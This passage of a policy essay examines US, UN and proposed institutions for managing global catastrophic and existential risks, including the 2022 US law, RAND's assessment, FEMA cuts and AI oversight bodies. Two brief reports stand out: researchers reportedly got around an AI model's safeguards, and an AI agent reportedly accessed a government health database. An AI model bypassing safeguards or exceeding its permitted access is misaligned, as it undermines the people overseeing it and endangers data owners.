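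The bill's committee would not have been an existential risk office. The bill gave it no staff or budget of its own and guaranteed no seat to anyone outside the federal government. Its members would have been officials with other full-time jobs, meeting to support a report. But one co-chair would have spoken for the president and could have pressed a reluctant department to cooperate.

Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which considered the bill on 3 August. According to the committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), senators approved a revised text by voice vote. Federal agencies had given technical help with the drafting. The version that went to the full Senate kept the interagency committee and added members, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the US Agency for International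 Development (USAID). It also required a new assessment every ten years.

By 11 October, Peters and Portman themselves had dropped the committee. Their amendment to the Senate's defence bill, printed in that day's Congressional Record (2022), assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult other agencies. Negotiators made further changes before the bill became law on 23 December.

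| | Bill, June | Revision, August | Amendment, October | Law, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | President | President | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary, with FEMA's head |
| Interagency committee | Yes | Yes, larger | No | No |
| Assessment | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
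| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on keeping the government running | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Assessment must be unclassified, apart from an annex | Yes | Yes | No such rule | No such rule |
| Deadline for a strategy to protect the population | One year | None | None | None |

None of the official documents explains why the interagency committee was dropped. The Senate committee issued its report on 13 December, two months after its chairman had proposed a text without the interagency committee. But the report covers the August version and treats that committee as the centre of the bill. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022), which accompanied the final defence act, covers these provisions in one entry with many other homeland security measures, and says only that the agreement adopted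 the House's provisions with modifications.

The agencies' technical comments alone cannot explain why the October text dropped the committee, because those comments went into the August version, which kept it. Opponents did not strip it out at the last minute either, since the sponsors filed the October text. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the White House objected to Congress telling the president which committees to form, or that the sponsors found it easier to attach the measure to a package of homeland security laws if the duties fell on the Department of Homeland Security.

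Cost probably wasn't the obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the August version to have no effect on direct spending and to change revenue by less than $500,000 over ten years. It did not estimate what the agencies would spend from their yearly budgets to carry out the bill, but a committee of existing officials would not have cost much.

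### What the law requires

The U.S. Code requires the assessment to include experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The report must also analyse the most worrying threats, list every potential threat, including very unlikely ones, and explain what prevents the Secretary from assessing the risks better. It goes to two committees in each chamber of Congress.

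The Secretary has little power to act on the findings. The U.S. Code gives the post no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can ask the Department of Energy what it knows about nuclear risks, but the law provides no way to make the department change its plans. Sir Mark Walport raised the same problem in Britain.

The list of agencies also changed in a way that could weaken the assessment. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, was on the committee in the June and August versions but not in the October amendment or the law. The Federal Reserve's chair was removed between October and December. The U.S. Code allows for other participants, so the Secretary may still invite either of them. But judging whether a hostile state has a dangerous pathogen depends partly on intelligence, and the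 law doesn't require the Director to take part or the Secretary to review how well the intelligence agencies' warning systems work.

Smaller edits moved the law closer to ordinary disaster relief. The earlier texts defined the threats as those that could destroy civilisation or lead to human extinction. The final definition covers serious harm to civilisation and the failure of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Extinction remains in the separate definition of existential risk. The earlier versions also directed the government to consult experts from universities, private companies and non-governmental bodies. The law calls for experts on each hazard but doesn't specify where they should come from.

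### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND runs for the department, to write the first assessment instead of creating a team for it. RAND (2024) summarised existing knowledge about six hazards, which are nearly the same as the examples in the law. The main difference is that the law mentions emerging technologies in general, whereas RAND gave artificial intelligence its own chapter and covered engineered organisms under pandemics.

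RAND's staff reviewed existing research on how likely each hazard is and what effects it would have, and considered how the risk might change over the following decade and how good the evidence was. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to. The rise came from the hazards that people influence most (AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics), not from asteroids or supervolcanoes.

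These results are useful for setting priorities, but they aren't a full ranking. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date past eruptions, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A single number for each hazard would hide that difference. The assessment also helps somewhat in distinguishing global catastrophes from existential ones. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., notes that the assessment does not class climate change as an existential risk, even though it treats the danger as global and growing.

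RAND recommended that the government make such assessments a regular part of managing these risks and fund a coordinated research programme to reduce the uncertainty. It also called for more international cooperation, and for plans that would work even where research cannot determine how large a risk is. These proposals are sensible, but somebody has to pursue them. A contractor's job normally ends when it delivers the report, and the law gives no official the continuing task of following up on the recommendations.

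RAND, an existing research centre, already employed specialists in several of the fields, so using it was faster than hiring a permanent staff with the same range of expertise. Its analysts also did not work directly for the officials whose programmes they discussed. But the department commissioned the study and can choose a different contractor next time.

The timing is another weakness. The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter, announced the published assessment ten months later, on 31 October 2024, although the department may have given Congress its findings earlier. The next report isn't due until December 2033. Ten years may be a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, but it is much too long for AI, because models can be out of date within months.

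A study of six hazards does not by itself provide the comprehensive list the law requires. A permanent office could maintain such a list and add new dangers as they appear.

### The missing deadline and FEMA's decline

The law also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the government's interagency emergency plans, with a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA's head must then lead an exercise within a year to test the strategy, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

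Because the annex has no deadline, the later duties have no fixed dates either, and the Secretary could postpone the whole sequence indefinitely without missing a legal deadline. The August version of the bill would have required the strategy to be public, apart from any classified annex, but the final law does not. The public can use RAND's study to check the first duty but has no sure way under the law to check the second.

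Since 2025 FEMA has also been in a poor position to do this work. That January President Donald Trump suggested getting rid of the agency and set up a council to review it. The administration argued that FEMA was slow and bureaucratic, and that states should take the lead because they know their own needs. In March Trump signed an executive order directing states to play a larger part in preparing for disasters.

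In May the administration dismissed FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, one day after he told a House subcommittee that abolishing the agency would not be in the public's interest. Two more acting heads followed before the end of the year. In August more than 180 current and former employees wrote to Congress that a third of the full-time staff had left and that the agency was losing the ability to handle a major disaster. The department put several signatories on leave. It said it was removing waste and inefficiency, and that some of those who objected were attached to a failed system.

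The administration's argument for giving states more responsibility is fair for ordinary disasters, but it doesn't apply to the disasters in this law. A state that expects Washington to pay after every storm has less reason to prepare, and local officials usually reach the scene first. The strategy, however, has to assume that state and local governments have been largely put out of action, that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. If the states cannot act, giving them more responsibility leaves nobody to carry out the plan.

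The law also relies on other agencies continuing to exist. It requires the head of USAID, among other officials, to contribute to the assessment, but the administration closed the agency's operations in July 2025 and transferred what was left to the State Department. Someone else will have to explain in the next assessment how an outbreak or a famine abroad might develop.

### The White House pandemic office

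Pandemics are the only hazard for which Congress has created an office within the Executive Office of the President. On 29 December 2022, six days after the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law, President Joe Biden signed a spending act that established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general. Its job was to coordinate the departments' work on pandemics and advise the president.

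The office followed a long argument about where this work belongs. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Barack Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security inside the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. In 2018 the first Trump administration merged it with the staff who dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Biden restored a separate directorate in 2021, and Congress then established the office by law. In 2025 the second Trump administration moved the office's functions back into the Council, where Gerald Parker, an experienced biodefence official, ran them until he left that July.

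Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate after the 2018 reorganisation, defended it in the *Washington Post* in March 2020. He wrote that the Council's staff had grown too large, and that specialists in biological weapons, arms control and public health worked better as one team. Beth Cameron, who had run the earlier directorate, argued in the same newspaper that a dedicated unit would have helped the government act sooner against Covid-19.

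Morrison's argument is strongest for engineered diseases, since an attack and a natural outbreak may look alike at first and the Council's staff can read the intelligence on both. A separate office can also add another meeting to a crowded system. But as Cameron pointed out, when the same people are responsible for missiles and viruses, work on viruses will often have to wait, because there is usually a foreign crisis that needs an answer the same day.

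The 2025 move raises a problem that the 2018 merger did not, because Congress had established the pandemic office by law. The earlier directorate existed because a president wanted it, so another president could reorganise it freely. The administration could empty the pandemic office without repealing the law, by leaving its posts vacant and assigning the work elsewhere. Congress also lost some oversight, because the Council's staff do not normally testify before congressional committees.

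### The adviser Congress closed

Congress has also dismantled one of its own bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies to lawmakers. The office produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work.

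The Office of Technology Assessment was in some respects the nearest American equivalent to the commissioner that Boyd and Wilson proposed for New Zealand. It worked for Congress, published its findings and could contradict the executive. In 1984 it released a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, which concluded that the prospects for a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles were remote. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office refused, and outside reviewers supported it. A unit inside the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

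The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to cut its spending, and in 1995 they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. They said that its studies often took too long to help with a vote, and that universities or other congressional bodies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York, led an attempt to save the office, arguing that Congress would be less able to judge technical claims without its own experts.

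The complaint about speed was partly fair, because a thorough study could take well over a year. But that was a reason to ask for shorter studies as well. Closing the office saved very little compared with the budgets of the programmes it examined. Congress never repealed the founding law and could revive the office by funding it. Since 2019 a team in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has carried out similar technology assessments. That team could examine how well departments prepare for extreme risks, but it also has to cover the rest of science and technology.

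### Three places for AI risk

The government has assigned work on AI risk to several offices in quick succession. In 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The institute tested advanced models with their developers' agreement. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation and censorship. The renamed centre still tested models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also took on the job of defending American companies against foreign rules the department considered burdensome.

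Commerce has the technical staff and good relations with the companies, but it also exists to promote American business. An official there who finds a dangerous flaw in a leading American model may have to report it to a Secretary who wants that model to sell. Because testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can also stop cooperating.

The second seat is in the intelligence services. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In 2022 Congress had left the Director off its list of officials who would assess global catastrophes. Clayton can see secret information about foreign AI programmes and take it to the president. Much of the task force's work may have to stay secret because it involves such information.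 The next president could also dissolve the task force.

The task force's creation also shows how much an office close to the president depends on one person's opinion. Three weeks before the announcement, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. A president's interest can produce a task force quickly, but the task force can lose influence just as quickly.

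Some members of Congress have proposed returning the work to Commerce with much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

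| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

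Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. All three proposals would let the regulator direct private companies, which goes much further than anything in the 2022 law. They would also give that power to a department with a commercial mission. The sponsors could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator's head a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the Secretary's approval. Even then, the regulator would cover only AI, and nobody would have the job of deciding whether the next dollar should go to AI, pandemics or nuclear safety.

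### How well this serves Americans

The United States might reasonably build an office for its own citizens before anyone asks it to serve the world. Such an office passes the representation test if Americans have a formal say in it. They have one now, because they elect the president who appoints these officials and the Congress that writes their duties and receives the assessment. Most voters have probably never heard of the 2022 law, but their representatives can change it.

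The American system gives people who study one danger better access to the president than people who compare several. The pandemic office sat close to the president, as the Council's staff and the AI task force do now. A department head coordinates the all-hazards assessment without the authority of the White House or any guarantee of help from the intelligence agencies.

The United States does not pass the test on resources, and it will not until someone pays for the work between reports. The law funds no standing team, and FEMA has been losing staff. This should be the easiest test for such a rich country to pass. The government could afford specialists on all six hazards, and RAND's study shows that they exist.

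The most serious failure is a lack of independence. Every executive branch body now responsible for these risks answers to the president, and Hamilton lost the FEMA post after disagreeing with the president in public. The government also creates some of the risks itself, because it owns nuclear weapons, funds research on dangerous pathogens and buys advanced AI. The Office of Technology Assessment was free to publish findings that the Pentagon hated. The Government Accountability Office still has that freedom, but it has no mandate to monitor all the extreme risks continuously.

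Americans have better means of holding these bodies to account, at least in principle. Congress can call the Secretary to a hearing or cut the department's budget. The 2022 law makes this harder than necessary because it sets no date for the annex and drops the rule that the assessment be unclassified. A committee that wants to penalise the department must first show that it has failed, which would be hard without a deadline for the strategy.

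The offices have not lasted well either. A new majority closed the technology office, and a new administration emptied the pandemic office within three years of the law that created it. The ten-year assessment may last longer because it costs little and gives nobody a reason to oppose it between reports. Congress can expect the next one in 2033, when most of the officials who worked on the first will probably have left.

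## Whether the United States should run an office for the whole world

The United States has done little with its 2022 law, but it could still build a stronger existential risk office than any other country could. It is less clear that such an office should act for everyone, since about 96% of the world's people are not American.

### What the United States could bring

Ord's three lines of defence would have cost Britain about £4 million a year, and the American government could easily pay for something fifty times larger. It also has intelligence agencies that watch foreign weapons programmes and scientific agencies that already study several of the risks. An existential risk office would need the same reach across government as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director, Michael Kratsios, told a Milken Institute (2026) audience that it gets the State Department,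 the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the national laboratories talking to each other.

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the government can also give them orders. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told one of them, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

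No international body could have acted so fast. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN Security Council first met to discuss the safety risks of advanced AI on 23 September, and its members disagreed about whether international institutions should have any control over the technology.

But the order's legal basis is uncertain. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a notice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Rasser explains that it is unclear whether the law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a new law, but it could do much less about AI companies in China.

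Zoltan Istvan, a writer on transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits), would put the subject in the president's cabinet. In Newsweek, Istvan recalled once running for office on a promise to create a "secretary of existential risk". In the same article, Istvan suggests a constitutional amendment or an executive order to make governments spend a fixed share of national income on these risks. As an example of how little they spend now, Istvan says the United States spent little more than $90 million on asteroid detection in 2023.

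The article does not describe the secretary's powers, but a cabinet post would give the office far better access than FEMA has. A fixed share of national income would also protect its budget if the constitution set that share, because the next president could revoke an executive order. But presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, so the secretary would have little independence. And although Istvan wants to protect the whole species, only American politicians would choose the person in charge.

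### Counting only American lives

Protection from global catastrophes is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. The United States has about 330 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 4%. If a programme saves lives evenly around the world, a government that considers only Americans will count about one in 25 of the lives saved.

Counting only its own citizens greatly reduces what a government would be willing to spend. The US Department of Transportation values saving one life at about $7 million at the low end of its range. At that value, a government counting only Americans would pay no more than about $280,000 for each life saved worldwide. New Zealand would count roughly one life in 1,600 and would pay about $4,400 at the same value. China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people, so they would count many more of the lives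 saved, but the United States is much richer per person.

Counting only American lives, about one in 25 worldwide, may still be enough to justify a large programme. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They used Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which were 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so such an event would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of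 dying this way in the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then estimated the cost of a ten-year prevention programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They judged that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

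| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death, at least 5/9 of 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit arrives in ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

The benefit to Americans alone is more than one and a half times the cost. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so it would exceed the cost even without counting future generations. Under less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

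The weakest number is the reduction of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to accept that, across a thousand worlds like this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a judgement, but a fairly modest one, because it means removing about a twentieth of the risk. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. If Ord's figure for AI is ten times too high, the total risk is still about 9% a century, and the programme would have to remove about 7% of that risk to break even.

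Doubts about AI also make little difference to the cost. The measures that Shulman and Thornley priced individually add up to $319.6 billion, and more than nine-tenths of that is for biological threats. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth the money even if they only made outbreaks like Covid-19 less likely, so even a government that dismisses talk of extinction could accept the argument. By one estimate, that pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

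### What the calculation leaves open

The United States therefore has good reason to pay for this work out of self-interest, but it can do so without controlling the body that decides what protection the world needs.

The calculation also assumes that everyone on Earth is equally likely to die in a global catastrophe, so that whatever protects Americans protects everyone else in proportion. Real catastrophes would harm some countries more than others. In a nuclear winter, people in poor countries that import food would probably starve before most Americans did. An office that counted only American deaths might rank a grain reserve in Kansas above a measure that made nuclear war less likely, even if that measure would save far more people.

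Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners as well. They point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. But a later president can change such a rule, and foreigners could not vote to keep it.

If other countries shared the cost of the office, they would have a stronger claim to share control of it. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries. Coalition members would want to know how the office spent their money and would probably ask for seats on its board.

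Parts of the American programme also depend on international organisations, so Washington cannot carry them out alone. Shulman and Thornley would give the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches. They would also expand the International Atomic Energy Agency's capacity to check that countries comply with nuclear safeguards.

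### Conflicts of interest

People abroad would have no vote over an American office, however well it did its job. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government database of health statistics. If an American office had approved that agent, Australians could have complained to Washington but could not have removed the officials responsible.

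The office would also have to judge its own government. Ord recommends taking American intercontinental missiles off high alert, as do Shulman and Thornley, which would leave more time to recognise a false alarm. Defenders of the present arrangement reply that missiles ready to launch are harder to destroy in a surprise attack. An existential risk office should be able to say in public which side is right. Inside the executive branch, it would need permission from the president, who commands the missiles.

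The government's promotion of American AI creates another conflict. In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios announced that several government bodies, including the Export-Import Bank, would support countries that buy American AI (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He warned that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. That concern is reasonable, because rules that are expensive to follow can favour large firms. But Kratsios also runs the White House office that coordinates technology policy. By his count, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, so a mistake by his office would mostly affect people in other countries.

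The armed forces are also customers of the AI companies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

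Outsiders therefore could not tell whether safety was the real reason for the Commerce Department's June order. Some of the people Kahn quoted or described suspected further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by calling its own technology too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. But it said that the flaw was narrow and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government never officially published the letter.

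The danger may have been real, but the government was also in a dispute with the company over military contracts, and foreigners who lost access had no official explanation to examine. A US existential risk office would also be suspected of political motives whenever it criticised a company the president disliked or cleared one the president favoured. Rasser proposes an AI security review agency, established by law and protected from industry and political pressure. It would give companies a fairer hearing, but it would still belong to the US government.

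Other countries also could not count on American priorities staying the same. In December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, in a statement to the Security Council titled *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. By September 2025 Trump had replaced Biden, and the American representative told the Council that fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. An American office for the world could have lost its main purpose within nine months, without any change in the evidence.

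### US policy towards international bodies since 2025

The present administration does not want to protect the whole world. In CBS News' *U.S. to press allies to bolster counterterrorism efforts under new strategy*, Seb Gorka, the senior counterterrorism official on the National Security Council, said it was "untenable" to expect one hyper-power to protect everyone from every threat, and asked allies to do more. He was speaking about terrorism and shipping, but his argument was general.

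The administration has also been leaving international organisations. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended funding for certain UN bodies and began a review of American support for all international organisations. That review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing departments to withdraw from 66 bodies as soon as possible, 31 of which belong to the UN. For the UN bodies, withdrawal is defined as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits.

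Several of the 66 do work that an existential risk office would need. They include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate convention, its register of conventional arms and the UN University. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which governments set up to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, is also on the list. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House said it was withdrawing because the bodies operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The list omits the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization, though Trump had already ordered withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025.

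The United States has followed the same policy in its votes at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, which will publish yearly assessments of the technology's opportunities and risks. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

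The administration has also said that it opposes global rules for AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, and he repeated this to the Security Council in September. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

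The administration does cooperate when it can choose its partners. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, offered partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to global governance. Such agreements can reduce particular dangers, but they exclude countries that Washington does not invite.

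A future president could rejoin the 66 bodies and propose an office for the whole world, but other governments would have to consider that the next president might reverse both decisions.

### How other governments see American leadership

China's government presents American leadership as an attempt at domination. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that certain major powers were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China wants rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, a position it set out in October in the Xiong'an Vision. China has its own AI industry to promote, so these proposals are partly self-interested. But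 it would be very unlikely to give an American office information about its laboratories or weapons, and the office could not assess the world's risks well without that information.

European governments share some of Washington's objections to UN proposals but still want international institutions. In February the European Union welcomed the scientific panel and called its independence "essential to its legitimacy", and Britain's representative made a similar point. At the September meeting, France asked for an international framework to regulate AI.

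In November the European Union and the United States both objected to a draft resolution on AI that Russia had proposed in a General Assembly committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western countries particularly disliked its provisions on sharing technology. European governments have thus opposed the United States on an independent panel of scientists and sided with it against a Russian text. Their votes seem to depend on who would control the work and on what terms, as well as on whether the UN is involved.

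Developing countries mostly complain about being left out of AI governance. In February, Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee them a fair part in it. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives.

African ministers made the case more forcefully at the Security Council in September 2025. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for new technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what gunpowder and the slave trade had done to Africans, and asked for limits on the power of a few countries and companies. Kabba would probably see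 an American office as more of that power, even if its staff meant to reduce the danger.

These are diplomats' statements about AI, and most people in the world have never been asked about an American existential risk office. Still, the statements make it doubtful that other governments would readily accept such an office as their own.

### Possible answers to the objections

Supporters of an American office could reply that people will accept it if it works. This has largely happened with asteroids. NASA pays for much of the world's search for dangerous ones, and few foreigners object. But astronomers in other countries can check an asteroid's orbit for themselves, and the United States has no commercial or military reason to play down an impact. Other countries could not check an American office's claims about AI or nuclear war in the same way, and the United States does have commercial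 or military reasons to play down those dangers. Most successes against them would also be invisible, so the office could not rely on results alone to win acceptance.

The United States could also share control with its allies. Rasser wants the proposed review agency to work towards mutual recognition, in which allied countries accept one another's assessments. A joint board could go further and let allies vote on the office's priorities and on who leads it. The board would bring in more expertise and make it harder for one president to suppress a finding.

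Recent events make that less promising. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the June order barred all foreign citizens, including those of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A board of allies would have outvoted the United States on the UN's scientific panel, but if the president could ignore the board, he would not really be sharing control. The G7 countries also have only about a tenth of the world's people, so an allied office would represent more people than an American one but still leave out China, India and all of Africa.

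The United States could instead run an office that serves Americans and doesn't claim to speak for anyone else. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios said something similar to the Council: Americans' representatives will regulate on Americans' behalf, and other governments should do the same for their own people. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports this approach, because the programme is worth its cost even without counting the benefit to foreigners. Americans could vote out the politicians in charge of the office, and other countries could use its published research without accepting its authority.

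This answer works well for an office that assesses risks and warns about them, but less well for one that gives orders, because other governments cannot always protect their own people from American decisions. The June order, meant to protect American security, cut off users all over the world. A national office also cannot keep Americans safe on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned at the September meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

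The United States should build and generously fund the office for its own citizens, but should not present it as the world's office. The office should publish separate estimates of American and foreign deaths, so that readers abroad can see when its advice favours Americans at their expense. If it recommends an order that will affect people in other countries, it should give their governments the reasons, withholding only what security requires.

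## Placing the office at the United Nations

An existential risk office at the United Nations would answer to nearly every government, so it would avoid the main objection to an American one. Researchers suggested such an office in 2017, and campaigners asked for a similar one in 2021. The UN has created neither, but it has since set up several smaller bodies that do parts of the work.

### Two proposals

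The Global Priorities Project wrote only three paragraphs about its proposed UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. Its researchers had narrowed 107 ideas to three recommendations, one of which was to get the international community to pay more attention to existential risk. The office was one of five ways they suggested to do this, along with declarations, reports, training courses and a political representative for future generations.

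The office would mainly coordinate, because existential risks touch the mandates of many UN bodies and each may assume that another is handling a problem. It would support research on the risks and connect researchers with the UN bodies that deal with states engaged in risky activities. If a new danger appeared suddenly, the office would alert the whole UN system.

The Project thought the team should begin inside an existing body and leave once it could manage alone, or once new technologies had made the risks larger. It suggested two hosts, the UN's disaster risk office (then called UNISDR, now UNDRR) and its humanitarian office, OCHA. A host could lend the team staff and contacts while it built a reputation. But both hosts focus on disasters that happen regularly, as the Project acknowledged, so a small team working on extinction might lose most arguments about priorities. To become a separate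 office, the team would need steady funding and have to promise not to take money from other UN bodies. It might also need a member state to champion it.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, made its proposal in 2021, after about a thousand experts from 65 countries discussed the idea at its online World Future Day that March. *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021) describes a central office that would identify long-term threats, study how they might combine and coordinate efforts to prevent them. Existing agencies would continue to handle water shortages, ethnic violence and the concentration of wealth, because these problems do not threaten the species. The office would therefore use a definition close to the one Congress chose, whereas the Global Priorities Project also counted disasters that people survive but never recover from.

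The campaigners named ten threats. Several are familiar, such as nuclear war, severe pandemics, loss of control over AI and a lone individual with an engineered weapon. Others include an accident in a particle accelerator and the weakening of the Earth's magnetic shield. The list does not rank them, although some are much more worrying than others. Physicists have studied the accelerator scenario and found no danger, because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years. The office would first have to decide which of the ten deserve its time.

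### The letter to the Secretary-General

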